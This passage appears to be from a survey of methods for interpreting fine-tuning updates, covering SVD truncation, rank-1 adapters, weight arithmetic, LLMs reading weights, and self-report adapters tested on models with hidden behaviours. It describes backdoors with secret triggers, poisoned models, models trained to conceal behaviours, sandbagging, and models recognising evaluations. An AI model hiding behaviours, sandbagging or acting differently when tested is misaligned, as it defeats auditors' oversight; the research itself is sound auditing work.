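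One feature from this exercise shows how uncertain labels can be. It grew strongly early in post-training and made the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely. It was active on formatting, tool calls, seemingly random parts of images and some of the words in "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic". Someone who saw only the two words it made more likely, and not where it was active, might conclude that training had made the model loyal to somebody. Anthropic listed the feature as an interesting observation and drew no conclusion from it.

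Anthropic has since made the comparison a regular part of its reports. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on white-box model diffing and a longer one on inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. The trend that the feature comparison found in Sonnet 4.5 has therefore persisted, despite the lower rates in the early snapshot of Opus 4.5.

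### What the dictionary misses

A comparison of features can only list changes that its dictionary can express. Minder and colleagues measured how much their crosscoders left out by reversing the hybrid experiment. They kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activations that no feature accounts for. Over full answers, this brought the output slightly closer to the chat model's than replacing the reconstruction had, but it did far worse near the start. The features therefore explain how a chat model begins an answer better than how it continues, and over a whole answer the reconstruction error contains at least as much of the change as the features do.

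The same problem could affect the comparison of Claude snapshots. An autoencoder trained on one snapshot may have no feature for a concept that appears only later. Anthropic checked that the total reconstruction error stayed stable, but a rare concept adds very little to that total. Ordinary crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning for the same reason. A stricter check would run the final model on the honeypot scenarios with every activation at that layer replaced by its reconstruction. If the model then stopped calling the scenarios tests, the autoencoder's features would be missing something that matters for this behaviour, and so would any list of the features that grew.

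## Reading the update matrices directly

Comparing circuits, activations or features requires running text through both models, so the result depends on the choice of text. The weight update contains the whole change, including behaviour that the chosen text would not trigger. The individual entries of an update matrix reveal little, but the matrix also has structure that one can compute without running the model.

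### Splitting a matrix into components

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component works like a rank-1 adapter, with vᵢ as the input pattern and uᵢ as the vector added to the layer's output. Every uᵢ and vᵢ has length 1, so the singular value σᵢ sets the component's strength. Components are ordered from strongest to weakest. Their input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are their output vectors.

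The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Stable rank divides this total by the strongest component's part of it:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Suppose an update has singular values 3 and 1. Its ordinary rank is 2, because it has two components. Its squared size is 9 + 1 = 10, so its stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.1. Keeping only the first component preserves 90 per cent of the squared size, and no other rank-1 matrix comes closer to the original. If the singular values were 3 and 3, the stable rank would be 2 and the first component would account for only half of the squared size.

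A low stable rank therefore means that most of a matrix's size lies in one direction. In Shiromani's measurements, the size of an update was a poor guide to its effect on the model's output, so the missing 10 per cent could still matter a great deal.

### Keeping only the strongest component

In 2026, researchers turned this into an auditing method called SVD rank truncation and tried it on the AuditBench models. Most matrices in the adapters they examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest component held at least half of the squared Frobenius norm. AuditBench had trained each model to have a hidden behaviour, then trained it not to confess that behaviour. The researchers guessed that the strongest component carried the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones carried the training against confession. If so, deleting the weaker components should leave a model that still has the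 behaviour but confesses it.

The test had four steps:

1. Compute ΔW = BA for every matrix the adapter changes, and keep only its first component.
2. Add these rank-1 matrices to the base model and give it 15 prompts that ask about unusual habits. One prompt invites the model to imagine a private confession box.
3. Have GPT-5 read the 15 answers and list ten possible hidden behaviours.
4. Have another language model judge whether any of the ten matches the true one.

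Over nine repetitions, truncation succeeded 85 to 98 per cent of the time on models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18 to 38 per cent on models trained on transcripts. The researchers estimate that plain conversation succeeds on about 40 per cent of the transcript-trained models, so truncation may have been worse than no tool for those models.

Truncating the adapter to rank 1 brought the Contextual Optimism model, which praises only researchers from Anthropic, closer to describing its own behaviour. With the full adapter, it gave the confession-box prompt a bland answer about hedging its opinions. With the rank-1 version, it answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested posing as an AI researcher to test this. None of AuditBench's own white-box tools had helped with this behaviour, although those tools had to work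 without the base model.

The two kinds of model differ because truncation can, at best, undo the training against confession. Before that training, the document-trained models often described their behaviour when asked, while the transcript-trained ones rarely did, so there was little for truncation to restore. Geometry may also contribute, since the document-trained adapters had lower stable ranks, which might mean that their hidden behaviour is easier to separate from the rest.

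The researchers state that their results are consistent with their explanation of the mechanism but don't confirm it. They also know of no strong theoretical reason why training should put two behaviours into separate components. SVD always produces components at right angles, whether or not the behaviours divide that way. Because the test relies mainly on the model's descriptions of itself, it doesn't show that the first component produces the hidden behaviour in ordinary conversations.

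Two experiments would help settle this. One would keep only the weaker components and check whether the hidden behaviour disappears. The other would scale the whole adapter down to the magnitude of its rank-1 part. If the scaled-down adapter produced confessions just as readily, the strength of the update would matter more than which component was kept.

The researchers also briefly tried this on the reward-model sycophant, whose adapter has much higher stable ranks. GPT-5 again had ten guesses, so it could name at most ten of the 52 biases.

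| Components kept per matrix | Biases correctly named | GPT-5 suggested reward models as the cause | Mentions of "reward model" in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 |

With three components, the model explained one habit by claiming that reward models penalise specific dates. This begins to reveal the aim connecting the biases, which Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never did. But going from two components to three added only two mentions in a single small trial. An auditor would also have to decide how many components to keep without knowing the answer in advance. The researchers suggest using the stable rank as a guide. They haven't tested truncation on full fine-tuning, which tends to produce updates with a different distribution of singular values.

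### Training an update small enough to read

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, forced the update to be small during training instead of truncating it afterwards. They wanted to know what changes when a chat model becomes a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, once with full fine-tuning and once with a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix. The adapter has less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the base model.

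| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares are less precise than they look because AIME has only 30 problems a year. The adapter gained eight problems and full fine-tuning gained eleven.

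In a rank-1 update, the row A turns the input into a single number that scales the column B, and this number is a natural quantity to interpret. The adapter changes three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of 64 layers, so there are 448 such numbers for every token. Ward and colleagues recorded them over the whole training set. For each number, they gave GPT-5 mini the 64 passages where it was most active and asked for a description of at most ten words. One number was consistently high at the word "Wait", another at single-letter variables in maths, and a third at the digits that give positions in the names of molecules. Ward and colleagues chose these examples because they were clear.

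GPT-5 mini rated only 22 per cent of the adapter's 448 numbers as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the base model's neurons on the same text. Compared with those neurons, the adapter's numbers more often tracked answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that steer a line of reasoning. This comparison matters because any part of the model would seem to be about maths if examined only on maths texts.

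To find finer distinctions, Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. It produced roughly 2,000 features, and GPT-5 mini rated 62 per cent of them as having one clear meaning. One feature is active at "Hmm", and another at "is" when it means "equals" in a definition.

All these labels describe when a component is active, which depends on A. Its effect on the model once active depends on B, and checking that effect takes an intervention. Ward and colleagues removed components one at a time and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. Components in later layers mattered most, especially layers 44 to 46 and 62, and MLP components mattered more than attention components. Removing all the attention components lowered the test scores but left them above the base model's. Removing all the MLP components did severe damage and took one score below the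 base model's.

These ablations show which parts of the adapter are important, but not whether the labels are correct. Ward and colleagues tried to test the labels by steering with single components, but the results were inconclusive. They had to push a component to more than 50 times its normal strength before anything noticeable happened, and then the model kept writing "Wait" and backtracking. A component labelled "molecule numbering" might have that role or might only be active alongside something else that does.

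It is also uncertain whether the findings hold for the full update. The rank-1 adapter is not the strongest component of the full fine-tuning. It is a separate update that training found under a tighter constraint, and Ward and colleagues compared the two models' scores rather than their internals. Similar scores don't imply similar changes. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained the same model on the same data with six different losses and compared the updates by cosine similarity. This treats each update as one long vector of numbers:

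cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight the examples gave updates in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimisation gave an update at right angles to these and a higher score on school maths, 93.5 per cent against 87 to 88. A model can therefore improve at the same task through quite different changes to its weights.

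Researchers would have to test an explanation of the small adapter on the full update before applying it there. For example, if the component for "Wait" makes the adapter-trained model reconsider its work, removing the same output direction from the fully fine-tuned model should make that model reconsider less often. Without such a test, the labels describe only one way to make this model reason better, learned from a small dataset of about 10 million tokens. Researchers have used rank-1 adapters in the same way to study emergent misalignment.

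### Subtracting opposed updates

SVD splits an update into parts without any information about behaviour. Contrastive weight arithmetic starts from a behaviour and looks for a direction in the weights that corresponds to it. To find a direction for sycophancy, for instance, researchers tell a model to be sycophantic and collect its answers to simple questions. They collect a second set under the opposite instruction. They then delete the instructions from both sets and fine-tune one copy of the base model on each, using LoRA. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is the direction:

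w = W(trait) − W(opposite) = ΔW(trait) − ΔW(opposite)

The base weights cancel. Ideally, whatever both copies learned from the shared format and subject of the questions also cancels, leaving mostly the trait.

On sycophancy tests that differed more from the training examples than earlier tests had, steering a model's activations was surprisingly weak. Steering its weights, by adding a multiple of w to them, did more to change what the answers claimed as well as their tone. Both methods were also tried as repairs for a model fine-tuned on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. A model can solve these by copying the user. In the test problems the user was always wrong, and steering the weights again worked better.

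Another experiment used a model trained on school maths problems, which it learned never to refuse. The developers built a refusal direction from some blatantly harmful questions, and the test hid harmful requests inside maths problems. Steering the weights made the model refuse these requests, but steering the activations with the same examples did not. Mixing the harmful questions and refusals into the training data also helped a surprising amount.

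Successful steering shows that w can cause the trait. To explain someone else's update, we also need to know whether it moved the weights in the same direction. The developers measured this with the cosine between w and the new ΔW, which doesn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves. They built a direction for "evil" and compared it with updates from training on narrow harmful data, which can cause misbehaviour on unrelated questions, and with updates from control data. The cosine was higher for the harmful data, with a few odd exceptions.

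Some of the "evil" directions came from updates on other harmful datasets of this kind, and others came from answers to personality questions. The directions from personality questions are stronger evidence, because two harmful datasets could produce similar updates just by resembling each other in style.

A cosine can only test for a trait that somebody has already built a direction for. An auditor who had built directions for evil and sycophancy would learn nothing about a preference for goblins. The developers doubt that one possibly unreliable number for evil would be of much practical use. They add that the direction may capture only bad behaviour that people can recognise and write instructions for. It would also miss misbehaviour that comes from reasoning in the moment rather than from a disposition stored in the weights.

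### Reading whole networks

In November 2026, a blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew wide attention to the more ambitious idea of having a language model read the numbers. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. These were whole weights rather than updates, since the networks had no base model to subtract. The work is still relevant to updates, which are also matrices that someone would like described in words.

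Without tools, Astra read four networks that play simple video games and named all four games. For the Breakout network, it read 17,253 weights and was 99 per cent confident in its answer. It also recognised which of three image generators drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles, but it wrongly described the filled shapes as outlines.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the reading and writing experiments within days, but not the repairs. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both models' accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, so their answers did depend on the weights.

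However, they depended mostly on the first layer. The games are played on a ten-by-ten grid, and each network input stands for one kind of object in one cell, with a label such as "agent" or "obstacle". During training, weights from cells that an object never enters keep their small initial values, so the first layer works as a map of where objects appear. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) plotted this map with three lines of code and argued that a person could recognise most of the games from it.

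Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and interpreted the action that hits them as one to avoid. In a game where an asteroid falls towards a spaceship, it described the layout well, missed that the ship fires the projectiles, and called the game Frogger each time. Its only success at working out a rule that the layout didn't show came in a shooting game, where "up" and "down" had strong weights although the player never moved vertically. Astra inferred from this that they must fire shots.

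In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) removed the map by training Atari networks on the console's memory instead of a grid. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, possibly helped by published lists of what each byte of memory holds. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when Kundu showed it the middle layers of models trained on Python, Japanese in Latin letters, or English, it answered "English" all 15 times. These results fit the judgement in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) that such reading combines local arithmetic with prior expectations.

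### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

To test Astra's diagnoses, Takehi and colleagues also had it repair networks. If a diagnosis is correct, changing the weights Astra identified as the cause should remove the fault. One network drove a simulated car that stalled at a ramp. After Astra edited 3.5 per cent of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, the car succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

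The best-known repair involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself endlessly when reasoning. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post, 85 of its first 96 answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on practice problems up to 50 times, but could not train it. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the activations. It then subtracted this direction from 64 columns of weights in each layer, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

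The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 per cent. Scores rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent on MATH-500 and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on an instruction-following test. Takehi and colleagues also edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, but the best edit raised its maths score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. The edit to Qwen evidently raised its maths score by reducing loops, not by teaching it mathematics.

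Kundu's replication shows why a successful repair is weaker evidence than it seems. Using the same small model and 50 runs on practice problems, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the maths score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent without changing the direction that Astra had blamed. Instead, it changed the last step of the computation by rescaling the final layer's output, which makes the choice of the next token more random, and adjusting the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. Rescaling alone raised the maths score to between 20.9 and 22.1 per cent and produced nearly all of the gain in following instructions.

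Both edits stop the loops, but they can't both be corrections of the original cause. More randomness will break many loops whatever started them. Astra's diagnosis may still be right, since its edit was specific and worked as predicted. A proper test would subtract other directions of the same size from the same columns, and check whether adding the blamed direction to a healthy model causes loops. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* makes the related point that an edit that improves a test score may come from search rather than understanding.

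Loops may also be an unusually easy fault to repair. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing and writing weights. The best models could read small networks and write working game-playing networks, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### From whole weights to updates

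A few of these experiments do involve fine-tuned models. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, one fine-tuned to be honest and the other to be sycophantic. From the weights alone, it failed to pick out the sycophantic one in all four attempts. It succeeded for all three pairs once it was given the attention patterns on prompts it had written. In Kundu's version, Claude Opus 5.5 was correct six times out of six, using the weights, the vocabulary and the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens). It made two attempts on each of three pairs, so a superficial difference between the models could have produced the whole result.

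Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read weights without using any code. They gave it two language models with 190 million weights, one of which they had poisoned so that a trigger word made it write gibberish. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten attempts. When they added the poison by fine-tuning the clean model, Astra was right in seven of ten, which could easily be luck. Here the difference between the two models is a weight update in the usual sense, a small change spread over all the weights. Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early.

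The test that came closest to explaining an update used four LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave the model a harmless character, such as a gloomy but helpful assistant, and two made it lie or run a scam. Given the base model and one adapter of each kind, Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 attempts. Random guessing would do that well about 1% of the time if the attempts were independent, but the four adapters make only four such pairs. Astra never described what the malicious adapters did. The reasons it gave were about where in the network the adapter's entries were largest, and a rule like that might fail on other pairs.

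When the malicious adapter instead had a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, and none of its 64 attempts identified the trigger or the behaviour. It could only read the adapters as text files, so it had no practical way to compute even their singular values.

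## Adapters that make a model describe its own update

GPT-6 Astra could not identify any backdoors when it read LoRA adapters as lists of numbers. Another approach is to add the update to the base model and ask the resulting model what it has learned. The update then takes part in computing the answer, and its matrices don't have to be converted into text first.

### What fine-tuned models can already report

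These adapters build on the observation that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a behaviour that their training data only demonstrated, an ability known as behavioural self-awareness. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to Betley and colleagues (2025). In one experiment, researchers train a model on examples in which it always chooses the riskier gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, then ask it, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In another, the model learns to write insecure code and then has to say how secure its code is. In a third, it learns a game in which it must get the user to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself or revealing the game, and then has to name the word.

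Bozoukov and colleagues repeated these experiments with a very small update, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. The model described itself correctly in all of its answers about risk, 85 per cent of those about insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent of those about two secret words. These figures come from the best layer in each case, so they slightly overstate the small adapter's performance. Rank-32 adapters on every layer gave 100, 82, 72 and 68 per cent, in the same order. The team then removed the adapter and steered the base model with the main direction in which the adapter had shifted its activations. Steering alone gave 100, 76, 64 and 53 per cent.

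A single vector can be enough to produce a model's self-description. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA fine-tuning often amounts to adding a constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept. A model steered towards risk will favour the word "risk" in many contexts, including when it is asked about its own preferences. The update may thus produce a correct answer without the model examining its own conduct. Consistent with this, Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and that steering with one produced correct self-descriptions in the other setting only 10 to 22 per cent of the time.

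Outside such narrow cases, what models say about themselves is a poor guide to their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04, compared with 0.16 when the same models made predictions about "capable AI agents in general". Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24 for predictions about themselves and 0.28 for predictions about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a still higher correlation with a model's measured rates, at 0.35.

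These were mostly standard chat models with no single behaviour freshly trained into them, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one. It does suggest a control for any self-report, which is to ask a different model the same question. If both models give the same answer, that answer is not evidence about the first model in particular.

### Training an adapter on updates with known answers

Goel and colleagues proposed to improve self-reports by training. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts from a collection of updates to one base model. Each update ΔWᵢ comes with a question qᵢ about it and the correct answer yᵢ. They then train one further LoRA adapter, here called R, to minimise

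loss(R) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₍<ₜ₎ ; W + ΔWᵢ + R)

Here W is the base weights, yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer, and P is the probability that the combined model assigns to that token given the question and the earlier part of the answer. Training changes only R, which has to work with every update in the collection. If the collection is large and varied enough, R should also work with updates outside it.

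Because weights add, the base weights W, the update ΔW and the adapter R give the same model in any order. One can view W + ΔW + R as a fine-tuned model that R enables to describe itself, or view W + R as an interpreter that receives an update as input by having it added to its weights. However, R changes the same matrices as the update, so it may disturb what it is supposed to describe, and the base model is no longer there for comparison. A separate model that takes the update's numbers as input would avoid the interference.

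Few existing weight updates come with reliable labels, so Goel and colleagues made their own labeled updates. They picked 4,760 topics from a list they had generated, including the NBA and the Oracle of Delphi. For each topic, a language model answered 270 everyday questions in the style of a devoted fan who constantly refers to it. They then trained a rank-1 adapter to answer this way, but only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" followed by a code with the correct first three digits. When the code was wrong or missing, a second loss term kept the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the base model. For example, when asked whether language models are smart, the NBA model compares them to LeBron James if the message contains the right code, and otherwise answers normally. Each update cost less than three US cents in computing time.

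### Hidden topics and news headlines

The team trained R on 4,660 of the updates with the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. A language model judge rated how closely each answer matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was art exhibitions, and "Looping" scored 2 for the Möbius strip. The table gives average scores. In every column except the last, another language model read the fine-tuned model's answers and guessed the topic from them.

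| Base model | Direct question | 20 ordinary questions | The same kind of questions with the trigger | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On the larger models, the adapter did about as well as an interrogator who already had the trigger. An agent based on GPT-5.1 that could ask both the base and the fine-tuned model 20 questions of its own did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions, and allowing it 100 questions on Qwen3-4B hardly helped.

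R reached similar scores when trained on only part of the collection. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 after training on 72 labelled updates and 4.17 after training on 291, and the gains were small beyond about 1,200. It also generalized to some updates unlike those in its training. Although it was trained only on rank-1 updates, it scored 4.79 on rank-64 updates to Qwen3-4B and 4.88 on those to Gemma 3 4B. When the secret trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, its scores on Qwen3-4B stayed above 4.5.

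Updates from full fine-tuning were harder to describe, with a score of 4.58 for Gemma 3 4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B. The Qwen models had learned their topics, since 20 questions with the trigger still revealed them with a score of 4.53. Raising the rank of the adapter R above 16 brought no further improvement.

For a second test, Goel and colleagues created 8,860 updates that each taught a model 100 invented news stories based on one headline. No story contained the headline. They used 8,760 of these updates to train a new adapter that makes the model state the headline. On the remaining 100 updates, the adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 1.00 for asking the model directly.

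A simple alternative came fairly close in this case, scoring 3.65 and 4.11. The fine-tuned model wrote a short news story, and another model summarised it. However, the story was requested with the exact prompt used in fine-tuning, which an auditor would not normally have.

The news adapter's wrong answers were as fluent as its right ones. One headline was about officials moving money from library renovation to road repairs, but the adapter's answer was that officials had delayed road repairs. Another was about removing armed officers from schools, but the answer was about removing school uniforms. The judge gave these answers a 3 and a 2. An auditor without the true headlines could not tell them from answers that scored a 5.

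Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news updates, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic updates. Another model had first converted the answers into the right format, so format alone can't explain the failure. Goel and colleagues attribute it to the limited variety of their training data. Each adapter had learned to extract one kind of fact from one kind of update, but the goal was to answer any question about the difference between two models.

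### Why the triggers stayed hidden

An auditor who knows that a model has a hidden bias toward the NBA also wants to know what triggers it. Goel and colleagues trained further adapters on the same topic updates to report the trigger, a secret three-digit code. The adapters recovered the code for none of the 100 test updates on any of the five base models. Guessing would be right about once in a thousand attempts, so we would expect 500 failures from adapters that had learned nothing about the code.

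Goel and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call partly speculative. A model only has to produce some variant of the hidden behaviour to report the topic, but to report the trigger it has to work backwards from the part of the network that checks for the code to an input that would pass the check. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible.

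The adapters' failure to report the code may have a simpler explanation. The digits appear only in the user's messages, while training changes what the model writes in reply. The update therefore makes the model more likely to write about basketball, but not more likely to write the digits. Fine-tuning models to sometimes repeat the code in their answers would test this. If adapters could then report the code, the main obstacle would be that the original models had not learned to write it, rather than the difficulty of working backwards through the network. An auditor who knew the format could also try all 1,000 possible codes, and Goel and colleagues expect that combining self-reports with this kind of search would help.

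A report can also include a trigger that doesn't exist. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested two later kinds of reporting adapter in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. With both, the reports often included the right behaviour but a false trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish".

### More varied training and a stage against invention

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters keep the basic design but change the scale, the training data and the final stage of training. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has almost nine times as many weights as the largest model in the earlier work. The fine-tuned models covered eight categories of behaviour. Some had harmless quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and others had backdoors, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. Some played a harmful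 role, such as downplaying fire risks, or a benign one, and others followed a crude rule, such as always choosing the cheapest house. The adapter behind the main results was trained on 598 models from six of these categories.

Adapters can rely on accidental clues in such a collection, including the constant bias that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. Shenoy and colleagues therefore made several categories less uniform. In one category, only 6 to 15 per cent of the training examples showed the behaviour. The training data for backdoored models included other models' triggers, followed by normal answers. For models that learned a rule of thumb, another model rewrote the training answers to follow the rule without stating it.

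The first stage of training uses the same loss as before. The second is meant to discourage invented reports and works as follows:

1. Keep a tenth of the models out of the first stage.
2. Let the adapter describe these models, and have a language model judge score each description from 1 to 10 against the truth.
3. Form pairs in which the better description scores at least 7 and the worse one at least two points less. Add pairs that set the true description against a description of some unrelated behaviour.
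4. Train the adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

This raised the verbalization rate, the share of a model's answers that correctly describe its trained behaviour. The gain was larger on AuditBench than on most of the training categories, which is encouraging because the AuditBench models were trained differently and were taught not to disclose their trained behaviour.

With the adapter as an extra tool, AuditBench's investigator agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of runs. The next-best tool reached 53 per cent, and the best tool that reads a model's internals, the activation oracle, reached 44 per cent. A six-point margin is not large on a benchmark with only 14 distinct behaviours. The agent could also check reports by talking to the model, and it had ten guesses, so it could follow some false leads and still succeed.

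Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This shows that the adapter covers many behaviours, but the standard is easy to meet because one correct answer among many is enough. An auditor who doesn't know the truth still has to pick out the correct answer.

With the adapter, the reward-model sycophant revealed 16 of its 52 biases in response to 100 general questions, compared with two without it. The model had learned one of the 16 by generalisation rather than direct training. The adapter may have missed the aim behind the biases because it was trained on models labelled with one behaviour each, so its training did not reward finding what several behaviours have in common. An adapter trained on models with several behaviours that serve a single purpose might do better, but Shenoy and colleagues did not try this.

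The adapter also gave partial warning of harmful fine-tuning that someone had disguised so that an inspection of the training data might miss it.

### What scale and variety contribute

Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of the three changes. They trained adapters on the same five categories for Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on new behaviours from those categories. The verbalization rate rose from 37.7 per cent for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10 per cent at every size, so the training had more effect on the larger models.

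Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, though mostly with the kinds of behaviour used in training. On Qwen3-14B, going from one training category to seven raised the verbalization rate for new behaviours of those kinds from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9 per cent with one category to 10.0 per cent with five, then levelled off. The number of behaviours in each category mattered less. A Llama adapter trained on 40 per cent of the behaviours in each category did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them.

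These numbers are somewhat reassuring for a developer who fears a particular fault, because training the adapter on related faults makes it much more likely to report that one. For faults nobody has thought of, the AuditBench figure is the relevant one.

The categories included in the training mix also affect the results. In a comparison of adapters without the second training stage, including the benign roles reduced the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that many harmless examples train the adapter not to predict harm. If so, a report depends on both the model being examined and the answers that the adapter's training made more likely.

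### Reports of behaviours that are not there

The same expectations produce false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to models that had none of the behaviours it was trained on, it still tended to describe behaviours from its training collection, especially with the unmodified base model. One recurring false report was that the model plays down medical emergencies. The verbalization rate doesn't measure these errors, because it counts only correct reports of behaviours the researchers know are present.

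False positives weaken these reports, as an experiment with sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) shows. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to sandbag, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter trained partly on other sandbagging models. With it, 33.0 per cent of the answers about the two models described some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 per cent of the answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

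A model with the adapter is therefore about 2.1 times as likely to claim sandbagging if it does sandbag as if it doesn't. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such claim raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 19 per cent. Repeated answers from the same model don't count as independent evidence, since a model that claims sandbagging once will probably do so again. The details of the claims were also mostly wrong. Typically, the model claimed to fail on a certain kind of question unless the user supplied a password, which is how the sandbagging models used to train the adapter behaved. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama models for comparison, so the rate of false claims about those is unknown.

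Kutsyk and Zieliński independently tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked 100 general questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five described the right behaviour. Hit rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent and were hard to predict. The adapter scored 100 per cent on a model that slips French phrases into English replies, but zero on one that switches entirely to French when given a trigger. Across the eight models, 59 per cent of its answers made a distinctive claim about the wrong behaviour. On the two models where it scored zero, at least 99 per cent of its answers did so.

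The adapter's two perfect scores may overstate how well it works, because both were on models that Shenoy and colleagues had released, and the published training script suggests that the adapter was trained on those models. Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm this.

They also found that the hit rate depended strongly on the fine-tuning settings. When they retrained the model that inserts French phrases with a higher adapter rank and stronger adapter scaling, its hit rate fell from 100 to 10 per cent, although its behaviour was the same. That version also left the network's last layers unchanged, but including them did not raise the hit rate. The model that switches to French, when fine-tuned with settings like those in the adapter's own training, had a hit rate of 13 per cent with the adapter and 27 per cent without it, so in this case the adapter made a correct self-report less likely.

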